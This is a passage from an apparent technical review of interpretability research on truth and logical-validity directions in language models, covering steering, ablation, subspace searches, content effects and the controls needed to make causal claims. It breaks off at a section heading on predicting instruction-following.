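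The linear view predicts that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. A small piece of a network is enough to break the first prediction. Let s be an activation's score along a direction, and let a later layer compute

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

This equals 1 when s is 2, and 0 when s is below 1 or above 3. A second set of neurons could respond only to scores between 5 and 7. Adding the direction at strength 2 would then trigger one behaviour, and adding it at strength 6 would trigger another.

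Critics might object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial because training selected them for these effects. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by training often steer the model better. Hewitt adds that anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and artificial vectors should define "natural" precisely, but accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

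These experiments give reason to doubt that a vector represents truth just because adding it makes the model answer TRUE. They do not show that a truth direction computed from averages changes its meaning with strength. Testing a truth vector at a single strength is also inadequate. If the vector represents truth, its effect should grow smoothly with strength over the natural range, and it should not cause unrelated changes within that range.

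### Why the search needs restrictions

Models may process directions non-linearly, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers can't solve this by allowing any function that translates activations into "true" or "false" instead of looking for directions. The paper considers a general test of explanations, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "check whether the statement is true, then answer", and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then uses the map to change a variable and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

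Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm in practice. The task was to work out from a sentence which person received an object. The models could not do it, yet their outputs matched the algorithm's predictions after every intervention because the map itself did the computation.

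A successful intervention is therefore informative partly because the map is restricted to a line or a small subspace. But this restriction also means that an intervention may fail because the model uses truth in a form the map cannot express. Any causal claim about a truth direction depends on an assumption about how simply the model stores truth, and interventions alone cannot fully check that assumption.

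### Controls for a causal claim

The following controls address most of these problems. They apply equally to subspaces for logical validity.

- **Random directions.** Repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length, or random subspaces of the same rank. Random directions usually contain little of the activations' variation, so Jiang also used ones with nearly as much variance as the probe's direction. They reduced relative accuracy by at most 0.004.
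- **A known case.** Check that the method works where the result is predictable. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ablated the direction of the correct word on 116 prompts that a model already answered correctly. The correct answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction of the same length.
- **A new probe.** After an ablation, train another probe on the altered activations to see whether the information is gone.
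- **Unrelated words.** Steering can make many words more probable at once. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore subtract the change for random words from the change for correct ones. If the log probability rises by 0.5 for correct words and 0.3 for random ones, they credit the direction with 0.2.
- **Several strengths.** Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the same multiple had very different effects for different probes. Reporting a range of strengths makes comparisons fairer and can reveal non-linear behaviour.
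- **Both directions, new wording.** Turn true statements false as well as false ones true, and repeat the test on paraphrases, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends.
- **Reversed questions.** Ask whether the statement is false. A vector that makes a statement seem true should now make the model say "no", whereas one that only promotes agreement will make it say "yes".

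The results of steering and ablation are most informative together:

| Probe accurate? | Steering changes answers? | Ablation changes answers? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction for this task. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The direction can influence answers, but the model has another route or another copy. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model needs something the ablation removed, and the steering was too weak or in the wrong place. Alternatively, the ablation did general damage. |
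| Yes | No | No | The model does not use the direction at this layer and position, or it has another copy. |
| No | Yes | Either | The direction affects something that influences the answer, such as how likely the text seems. |

These interpretations assume that intervening on random directions has much less effect. If it has as much effect, the result is not evidence about truth specifically. If ablation doesn't change the model's answers, the interpretation depends on how well the new probe performs. If the probe performs at chance, no linear copy of the truth information remains at that layer and position, so the answers must depend on something else. If the probe still succeeds, some of that information remains, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs to represent truth at all.

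## Finding a subspace for logical validity

Validity, unlike truth, is a property of whole arguments rather than single statements. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are, whatever they are about. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if a premise is false. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises. In another example, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Every statement in this argument is true, but the argument is invalid, because dogs also need water and the same pattern would prove that they are flowers.

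A truth direction should classify the conclusion about dolphins as false and the one about roses as true, while a validity direction should classify the dolphin argument as valid and the rose argument as invalid.

### Four argument forms

Much of the research on conditional reasoning uses four simple forms. Each starts from a rule, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", and adds a second premise:

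| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool. | The desk is pink. | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool. | The desk is not pink. | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink. | The desk is cool. | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink. | The desk is not cool. | Yes |

A warm pink desk is a counterexample to both invalid forms. It obeys the rule, which is only about cool desks.

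Validity depends on two features of the second premise. Let a be 1 if the premise is about the "if" part of the if-then rule and −1 if it is about the "then" part. Let b be 1 if the premise affirms that part and −1 if it denies it. An argument is valid when ab is 1, so the valid forms are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the invalid ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the valid forms from the invalid ones. A linear probe can therefore detect validity in the activations only after the model has combined the two features non-linearly.

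### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the part of a model's activations that supports such judgements. Their method, the minimal viable subspace, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and compute μ, the average activation there over neutral text unrelated to any of the tasks.
2. Choose a rank k and a matrix U, whose k columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.
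3. At every token position, replace the activation h with

   μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

   This keeps the part of h − μ that lies in the subspace and discards the rest.
4. Run the remaining layers normally, and compare the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt with the original ones.
5. Adjust U to make the two sets of probabilities as similar as possible. The loss is the average over prompts x of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

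   loss(U) = average of KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_U(· | x))

6. Repeat with other values of k to find the smallest one that preserves the model's accuracy on new arguments.
7. Remove the same subspace instead, by replacing h with h − UUᵀ(h − μ). This is the gentler kind of ablation described earlier.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers, μ is (1, 1), and the subspace is the line along (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 3) differs from μ by (3, 2), and the dot product of (3, 2) with (0.6, 0.8) is 3.4. Keeping only the subspace gives (1, 1) + 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.04, 3.72). Removing it gives (4, 3) − (2.04, 2.72) = (1.96, 0.28).

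The search needs no labels for validity, because its only target is the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Step 7 involves no further training, which gives some protection against the dormant pathways described earlier, because removing a pathway the model does not normally use should do little harm.

The search can miss a smaller subspace, so the rank it finds is only an upper bound. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate out of 4,096 carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward. At layer 6, the search got stuck at a loss of about 0.67, close to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the loss when a model that was certain of its answer is reduced to guessing between two. Forcing the subspace to include two fixed coordinates reduced the loss to 0.0034. Without this change, layer 6 would have seemed to have no small subspace for logic.

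### What one or two dimensions can do

Kean and Boix-Adsera applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Both models answered immediately, without reasoning in writing first. The dataset crosses the four argument forms with affirmative and negated rules, 14 phrasings, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one of real words and one of invented words. The phrasings range from "If the cube is little, then it is yellow" to statements that one set is a subset of another. Kean and Boix-Adsera dropped 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, which left 10,720 arguments. For each argument, the model has to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

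The subspaces were trained on 11 of the phrasings, with real words. They were tested on three sets of 256 arguments each: one with new content, one with the three remaining phrasings, and one with nonsense words.

The rank that the models needed fell with depth. The clearest results came from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Averaged over the two models, the effects were:

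| Task | Subspace removed | Only the subspace kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, three test sets (0.97–0.99 when intact) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Factual knowledge, word recall, cognitive control, multiplication | Largely unchanged | At or below chance |
| Predicting ordinary text | Almost unchanged | Badly disrupted |
| Multi-step deduction | Damaged | Damaged |

The models thus judged these arguments almost perfectly with only one or two dimensions of a layer left intact. Removing those dimensions reduced their accuracy to chance, so the later layers had no other usable copy of the information. The results for nonsense words also show that the subspace doesn't merely track how believable the content is.

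The arithmetic result is limited evidence because the multiplication questions used one-digit numbers, such as 4 × 9, which a model can probably recall without calculating. Two-digit products would have been more informative, but even the unmodified Qwen got only half of them right. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found closer ties between logic and other formal tasks. In a group of arithmetic, logic and code tasks, disabling the neurons most selective for one task reduced accuracy on the others by 32.0%.

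### Inference or verdict?

One or two dimensions are enough to store whether an argument is valid, though they are very few for working it out. The projection changes only the chosen layer's output, so the earlier layers run normally and can finish the inference, leaving only a yes-or-no result to pass on.

The timing in Qwen supports this reading, since linear probes could tell valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly by layer 21, just before the layer with the selective subspace. The fall in rank with depth is also consistent with it, because at earlier layers the model still has to pass on the content of each premise. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) instead traced the computation itself. It reports a content-independent circuit that is sufficient and necessary for the kinds of syllogism that models judge fairly well. A subspace at one layer could be the output of such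 a circuit.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, then found that differences in format explained the result entirely. Kean and Boix-Adsera avoid most clues from format by using the same phrasings for every argument form, but negation in the conclusion probably remains a clue. If denying "it is not pink" gives "it is pink", three quarters of the valid arguments have a negated conclusion, compared with one quarter of the invalid ones. Answering "valid" whenever the conclusion contains a negation would then be right 75% of the time. This can't explain accuracies of 97% or more, but it could help a probe in the early layers, where scores are lower.

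Results from Gemma give some evidence that the subspace encodes more than whether an argument is valid. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted activations in a rank-2 subspace, a line separated valid from invalid arguments in Qwen, while Gemma's activations formed clusters corresponding to the different argument forms. If the subspace encoded only validity, there would be only two clusters. Gemma's selective subspace is also at layer 21, three layers before its probes became nearly perfect, so later layers may still have to compute validity from the argument's form. However, the removal result for Gemma comes from a rank-1 subspace, which may not contain all these clusters. The clusters could also reflect traces of the wording or differences in the model's confidence about each form.

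In the last layer tested, the subspace represents the choice between the answers "1" and "2", which is even simpler than a verdict. Kean and Boix-Adsera showed this with two-option questions from MMLU, labelled 1 and 2 in one version and A and B in another. Before the subspace was removed, Qwen scored about 0.80 on both versions. Removing it reduced Qwen's score on the 1/2 version to zero but did not affect its score on the A/B version. The score probably fell below chance because the model stopped giving either of the permitted answers. In Gemma, accuracy fell on both versions and the difference between them was smaller, perhaps because its subspace represents the choice more abstractly.

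Removing the subspace at the middle layers mostly preserves performance on other questions that use the same 1/2 labels, so the subspace does more there than select a digit. It gradually becomes involved in other tasks at later layers. When only its two logic dimensions are kept, Qwen can again tell English sentences from nonsense at layer 26 and recall words at layer 30.

The multi-step deduction test, the corrected version of PrOntoQA described earlier, also suggests that the subspace encodes a judgment of whether a conclusion follows. Keeping only the subspace lowers performance, so one or two dimensions are not enough for following a chain of rules. Removing the subspace also lowers performance, so the two tasks share something, possibly a signal that a conclusion follows. Qwen's results on this test are hard to interpret because the intact model scores only slightly above chance.

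None of the control tasks involves judging whether a plain factual statement is true. Such a task would be a particularly useful comparison, because a single direction for "yes, that is right" could underlie judgements of both logical validity and factual truth. If removing the subspace also damaged judgements of factual statements about cities, calling it a logic subspace would be misleading.

### A repair that only changed the label

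Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how easily a change in a model's answers can be mistaken for a change in its reasoning. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement entails or contradicts another. The model always answered "entailment", so it failed to recognise, for example, that "Alice is married to Bob" rules out "Alice is married to Alice". Adding a steering vector at layer 13 of 16, but only for the kinds of rule the model got wrong, raised its benchmark accuracy to 100%.

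They then applied the same vector to rules that the model already handled well, such as inferring that Bob is a friend of Alice if Alice is a friend of Bob. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, as the model began to label valid inferences as contradictions. If the vector had repaired the model's reasoning, it should have left these answers unchanged.

The vector had only made the word "contradiction" more likely. In three other tests of reasoning, adding a constant to that word's score had the same effect on accuracy as the vector. Steering only at the final answer produced the full improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning produced none.

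This happened because the model's successes were all entailments and its failures were all contradictions, so subtracting one group's average activation from the other's captured the difference between the labels. Any attempt to steer towards validity carries the same risk if a model's mistakes are mostly of one kind.

### When believable conclusions seem valid

People are more likely to accept an argument as valid if they believe its conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same bias in most of the 14 language models it tested. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgements a content effect.

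Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises that relate three categories. They count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world. The table shows the accuracy of two models that answered without written reasoning:

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
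|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% |

The content effect is the average advantage when plausibility and validity agree:

content effect = ½ [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

For Qwen2.5-32B, this gives ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. The score would be 0 for a model that ignored plausibility and 1 for a model that judged only by plausibility. All ten models in the study had a positive content effect, from 0.063 to 0.418.

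Reasoning in writing before answering reduced the effect to about 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B and below 0.02 for Qwen3-14B. In November 2026, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* reported the same pattern for a different kind of inference, combining pairwise comparisons into an ordering. When the prompt reversed a real ordering, such as that of US states by population, models that answered directly tended to follow the real ordering instead of the one in the prompt. Reasoning made them more accurate.

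### Directions for validity and plausibility

To find the source of the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed two difference-of-means directions at the last token of the prompt. One separates arguments the model labels valid from those it labels invalid, and the other separates single statements it labels true from those it labels false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either direction could reverse nearly all the answers to the corresponding question.

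The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine of between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models above. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two control tasks, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.13. These tasks were to classify requests as harmful or harmless and to say which of two categories was more general. The plausibility vector could also reverse judgements of validity, and the validity vector could reverse judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, each vector did this on more than 75% of examples at some layer.

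Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be stronger when the directions for validity and plausibility were more closely aligned. An increase of 0.1 in their cosine similarity corresponded to an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models confuse validity with plausibility because they represent the two similarly. They suspect that training text is the cause, since most valid arguments people write down also have true premises.

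Part of this alignment could come from how they computed the validity direction. They grouped arguments by the model's answers, not by whether the arguments were valid. If the four types of argument were equally common, 68% of those that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it classified as invalid. The difference of means would then automatically include some of the difference between plausible and implausible conclusions, and more of it in more biased models.

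This can't be the whole explanation. With written reasoning, the models' answers were mostly correct, so the two groups would contain similar shares of plausible conclusions. Yet the directions were about as closely aligned as before. This also complicates the paper's account, because the bias nearly disappeared. Similar directions may allow the confusion without always causing it.

Another possibility is that both vectors partly represent the favourable verdict ("valid" or "true") that the model is about to give, much as a truth probe read after a question may detect the upcoming answer. The control tasks don't test this, because neither involves judging whether something is right or wrong. A better control would have the model judge something unrelated to validity or truth, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

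### Steering towards validity

Several groups have tried to reduce content effects by steering. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. At the best layer, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose only slightly in Qwen2.5-32B, from 81.6% to 82.2%. They report a rise from 86.5% to 96.7% in Qwen3-14B, but they also give 96.7% for that model with written reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error. The vector also captures every other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as the presence of premises, so it may work by indicating which question to answer.

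Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, instead subtracted the average activation when a model answered wrongly from the average when it answered correctly. They tested strengths from −3 to 3 and reported the best:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
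| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed strength | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed strength | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed strength | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fixed strength | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sign chosen for each argument | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

The best steering strength for the smallest Llama was negative, although its vector should point from wrong answers towards correct ones. Valentino and colleagues observed that negative strengths generally made models more accurate on valid arguments, and positive strengths on invalid ones. This looks like a change in how likely the model is to answer "valid", similar to the label bias that Yuan and Vlachos found. Valentino and colleagues' measure of the content effect also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so reducing those differences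 lowers it even if plausibility affects the model's answers as much as before.

The last row of the table is K-CAST, a method that chooses the sign separately for each argument. It compares the argument's activation with those of labelled examples, decides from the nearest ones whether the argument is valid, and steers towards that answer. The large gain shows that Llama's activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use. But K-CAST works out the answer from the labelled examples and uses steering only to make Llama give it. The fixed vectors transferred to PrOntoQA with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for the smallest Llama but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

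Maraia and colleagues report larger gains. They rewrote each syllogism with letters in place of its content words, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y", and trained small neural networks to predict the language model's activations on the abstract version from its activations on the original. They then blended these predictions into the model's activations at several layers. Their score is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where validity and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. For example, with an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 30 percentage points, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

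Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1% to 97.0% in English. Without retraining, the same networks raised it from 52.0% to 68.4% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. However, the networks had been trained on labels to move valid and invalid arguments towards different activations, so they could have classified the arguments themselves and passed the result to the model. The 2,780 English examples used only 24 argument forms, and the random split probably put every form in both the training and the test data. Testing on forms left out of training would show whether the networks help the model to reason or just recognise forms they were trained on.

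*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Cho and Kweon, 2026) independently rebuilt a method that splits activations into "content" and "logic" and edits the logic part, with less encouraging results. The method made no significant difference to Qwen3-8B and made two of the other three models significantly worse. A probe detected validity with 82% accuracy at the best place in the model, but steering along a direction trained to detect validity worked no better than steering along a random direction of the same length. The data may partly explain these results, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the conclusions labeled valid, and another model accepted only 28% of a sample as strictly valid.

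Cho and Kweon had more success when they removed the direction for believability from Qwen3-8B instead of adding one for validity. Accuracy on their syllogisms rose from 97.5% to 100%, and the content effect disappeared. But the test had only 40 items, so the improvement is one more correct answer. With ten arguments of each type, one mistake shifts the content effect by 0.05, almost as much as the effect that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured in their least biased model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this problem, also found that a small test set can make an accurate system with little bias look much worse than it is.

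## Finding subspaces for multi-step deduction and rule-following

One or two dimensions can be enough to represent whether a single inference is valid. In a chain of inferences, the model also has to keep each intermediate conclusion for the next step, which may be why Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspace was not enough for multi-step deduction. Other researchers have looked for larger subspaces, assuming that the logic of a proof stays the same when its wording changes.

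### The same proof in words and in symbols

In April 2026, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, gave models the same proofs in two forms. One form is ordinary language: "Tweety is a bird. All birds can fly. Therefore, Tweety can fly." The other is symbolic: bird(tweety), then ∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)), then can_fly(tweety). At each layer, they looked for what the two forms have in common:

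1. Run the model on each problem with its worded proof, and average the activations over the tokens of the proof. Do the same with the symbolic proof.
2. Reduce each set of averages to its main components, keeping 98% of the variance.
3. Find one direction for the worded proofs and one for the symbolic proofs such that the scores along the two are as strongly correlated as possible. If three problems scored 1, 2 and 3 in words and 10, 20 and 30 in symbols, the correlation would be perfect. This is called canonical correlation analysis.
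4. Repeat until there are 32 pairs of directions. Keep the 32 for worded proofs, and convert them into a matrix U whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

The projection energy of an activation r is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

E(r) = ‖Uᵀr‖² / ‖r‖²

Suppose r is (3, 4, 12) and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates. The squared length of r is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, and the first two coordinates contribute 25 of that, so the energy is 25/169, or about 0.15.

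To steer the model, Fang and colleagues lengthen the part of each activation h that lies in the subspace:

h′ = h + λ ‖h‖ (Ph / ‖Ph‖), where P = UUᵀ

In the example, Ph is (3, 4, 0), or (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length 1. With λ at 0.1 and an activation of length 13, steering adds 1.3 times this scaled vector, giving (3.78, 5.04, 12) and raising the energy to 0.22. Unlike a truth vector, the added vector depends on the activation. It strengthens the part of the activation that already lies in the subspace at that token, without pushing towards a particular answer. The method steers at one layer, and only while the model writes out its reasoning.

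### What the steering improved

Fang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on three benchmarks. FOLIO has short stories with a hypothesis to judge, PrOntoQA has chains of five deductions about made-up categories, and ProofWriter has chains of three. ProofWriter comes in two versions, which treat unstated facts either as false ("closed world") or as unknown ("open world"). The table shows the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

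| Benchmark | Written reasoning | With three worked examples | Three sampled attempts | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 51.7% | 60.6% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.6% | 72.4% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| ProofWriter, closed world | 51.4% | 66.4% | 47.2% | 55.6% |
| ProofWriter, open world | 50.7% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 55.3% |

Steering beat plain written reasoning for every model on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 11.0 percentage points. Some of these gains come from small test sets. FOLIO's has 203 problems, so the 9.4-point gain in the table is 19 more correct answers. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so steering is not yet an obvious improvement on ordinary prompting. It can also be combined with other techniques. Adding it to the three sampled attempts raised PrOntoQA accuracy from 79.0% to 81.0%.

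Random directions, used as a control, gave no consistent improvement on PrOntoQA and often reduced accuracy, so the choice of subspace matters. A subspace computed from PrOntoQA also raised accuracy in two models by 2.6 to 4.4 points on LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions derived from Chinese civil service exams. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, barely changed (65.2% to 65.0%).

Steering may raise accuracy by helping the model finish within the token limit more than by improving its reasoning. Fang and colleagues marked a problem wrong if the model did not answer within 1,024 tokens. In one PrOntoQA problem, the unsteered model found the key fact but then kept repeating that it could not conclude anything, while the steered model stopped and answered correctly. Across PrOntoQA, steering shortened the reasoning by about ten lines on problems the unsteered model got wrong and lengthened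 it by two lines on those it got right. Counting how many of the newly correct answers came from problems where the unsteered model hit the token limit would help separate the two explanations.

### Shared logic or shared subject matter?

Two versions of a proof share subject matter as well as logic. For example, both versions of the Tweety proof mention birds and flying. The PrOntoQA problems all have five steps, so they differ mainly in their names, categories and answers, and canonical correlation analysis would find those differences. On FOLIO, which has no proofs, both forms ended with the same sentence giving the correct answer, so the subspace could partly represent the answer.

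The energies fit this concern, since they were highest at names and categories and lower at "not" and at words such as "all". The transfer to exam questions is evidence that the subspace contains something more general, because those questions do not use made-up categories. A more direct test would pair each worded proof with a symbolic proof of the same form about a different subject.

It is also unclear whether the model needs the subspace. Negative values of λ, which shorten the part of the activation in the subspace, reduced accuracy sharply. This is some evidence that the model needs it, but a negative value can reverse that part instead of just removing it. A random 32-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would contain, on average, 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of the activation's squared length, so the projection would be about 9% as long as the activation. A λ of −0.09 would then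 remove the projection entirely, and −0.12 would reverse it. Fang and colleagues did not remove the subspace outright, and they ran the HellaSwag control only with positive steering, so the damage from negative values may not be specific to logic.

### Reasoning in English, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su (2026) used more formats in *Beyond Language* and also removed the subspace they found. They took 18 kinds of problem, from modus ponens to mental rotation, and wrote three examples of each in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. At each layer of five small base models, they averaged the activations for each kind of problem across all formats, then kept the ten directions along which the 18 averages varied most.

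They then replaced the model's activation for one format with its activation for the same problem in another, at the last token, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| What they replaced | Share of top ten tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Ten random dimensions | about 99% |
| The ten dimensions of the subspace | 90–96% |
| The ten dimensions with the most variance | 60–74% |
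| The whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su conclude that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across formats. The experiment doesn't establish this. They chose directions along which different versions of a problem have similar values, so exchanging those values changes little, and the output would stay the same even if the model ignored the subspace. Random dimensions preserved even more of the output. A stronger test would copy in the values for a *different* kind of problem and check whether the output changed to match. (The paper's confidence intervals are also unreliable, since for all five models the interval excludes the estimate it belongs to.)

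Removing the subspace is a better test of whether the model depends on it. Doing so changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, depending on the model. Removing five dimensions that distinguish the formats changed them more in every model, by 0.70 to 2.02. The models therefore make some use of the subspace's ten dimensions, but the test measures only the change in next-token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the models can still solve the problem without them.

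The subspace may also represent the topic of a problem instead of the reasoning it requires. Distinguishing modus ponens from mental rotation doesn't require carrying out either. The Python version of modus ponens even defines a function called "modus_ponens", which reveals the category. Kean and Boix-Adsera's comparison of valid and invalid arguments with the same content is more informative about logic, although it covers only single inferences.

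### Reasoning as a path

Instead of looking for a fixed subspace, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, followed how activations change from one step of an argument to the next. They averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each step, which gives one point per step, and measured three things:

- **Position:** the point itself.
- **Velocity:** the change from the previous point. If the path goes from (1, 2) to (4, 3), the velocity is (3, 1).
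- **Curvature:** 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. For (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the radius is 0.71 and the curvature is 1.41. Three points on a straight line have a curvature of 0.

Their dataset has 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps, written out on 20 topics and in four languages. The table shows how similar the paths were in Qwen3-0.6B when two arguments shared a template, a topic or a language:

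| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Language thus most strongly affects where the activations are, and the logical template most strongly affects how they move. A method that measures only positions could miss this pattern. The pattern was similar in five other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

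It is less clear whether the paths reflect logic. All versions of a template make the same kind of statement at the same step. If the fourth step always begins with "Suppose" and the fifth with "Therefore", the paths could bend in the same places because the model distinguishes assumptions from conclusions, or because it responds to those words. Shuffling the steps doesn't settle this, because it disrupts both the logic and the order of the sentence types. Replacing one step with an invalid one in the same style would distinguish these two explanations. Zhou and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their results don't show whether a model needs these patterns. They also note that they cannot relate the paths to the accuracy of a model's answers.

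### From proofs to stated rules

Following an instruction also requires applying a rule, but the model can fail at more than one point. Suppose a prompt says not to use the word "very" in formal letters, then asks for a letter to a bank. The model has to represent the rule, represent that it applies to this letter, and act on it by choosing other words. A probe could detect any one of these steps even if the model failed at another.

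In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of instructions that can apply to the same word, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. They wrote 200 versions of each instruction and read the activations at its last token, before the model had seen the adjective. Linear probes identified the instruction from these activations with over 98% accuracy. All 200 versions of an instruction might share a word such as "antonym", so this result alone could reflect the wording rather than the task.

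They therefore tested whether the model could use these activations. They gave it only the adjective, preceded by a filler token, and copied the activation from the end of the instruction into the filler's position. This made the correct answer more likely, so the activation carried usable information about what to do.

Copying activations at two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing or steering one layer at a time can underestimate how much the model uses an instruction. Base models showed the same pattern and also distinguished the instructions linearly, so the representation doesn't depend on post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that post-training teaches the model to use the representation to select how it processes the question.

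### When a constraint applies

A probe can distinguish two instructions without detecting whether either is relevant to the current case. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested relevance using constraints unstated in the prompt. In one example, models had to choose between walking and driving to a nearby car wash. Most leading models chose walking, even though the car must be at the car wash to be cleaned.

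Each of 100 scenarios also had a version in which the constraint no longer applied, which showed whether models were right only because they were cautious. Llama-4 was right 79% of the time when the constraint applied but only 51% when it did not. Across ten models, asking them to reason step by step or list preconditions first raised accuracy by at most 4 points on average where the constraint applied, but widened the gap between the two kinds of case by 44 to 47 points.

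Linear probes distinguished the two versions with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The versions differ in wording, so the probes could partly be detecting how Li and colleagues removed the constraint. To test whether the models could use the information, they stated the constraint explicitly in another prompt and copied the final token's activation from that prompt.

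In Qwen, this multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to the tempting answer's by about 600 (an increase of 6.4 in the log ratio). The patch had little effect where the constraint did not apply, so it probably did more than copy over an answer. In GPT-OSS, the log ratio barely changed (−0.07). Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS represents the constraint but does not pass it on to the decision. That is plausible, but the information could still reach the answer by another route. The study also tested practical constraints that models have to infer, which may work differently from rules they are told.

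### Predicting whether a model will obey

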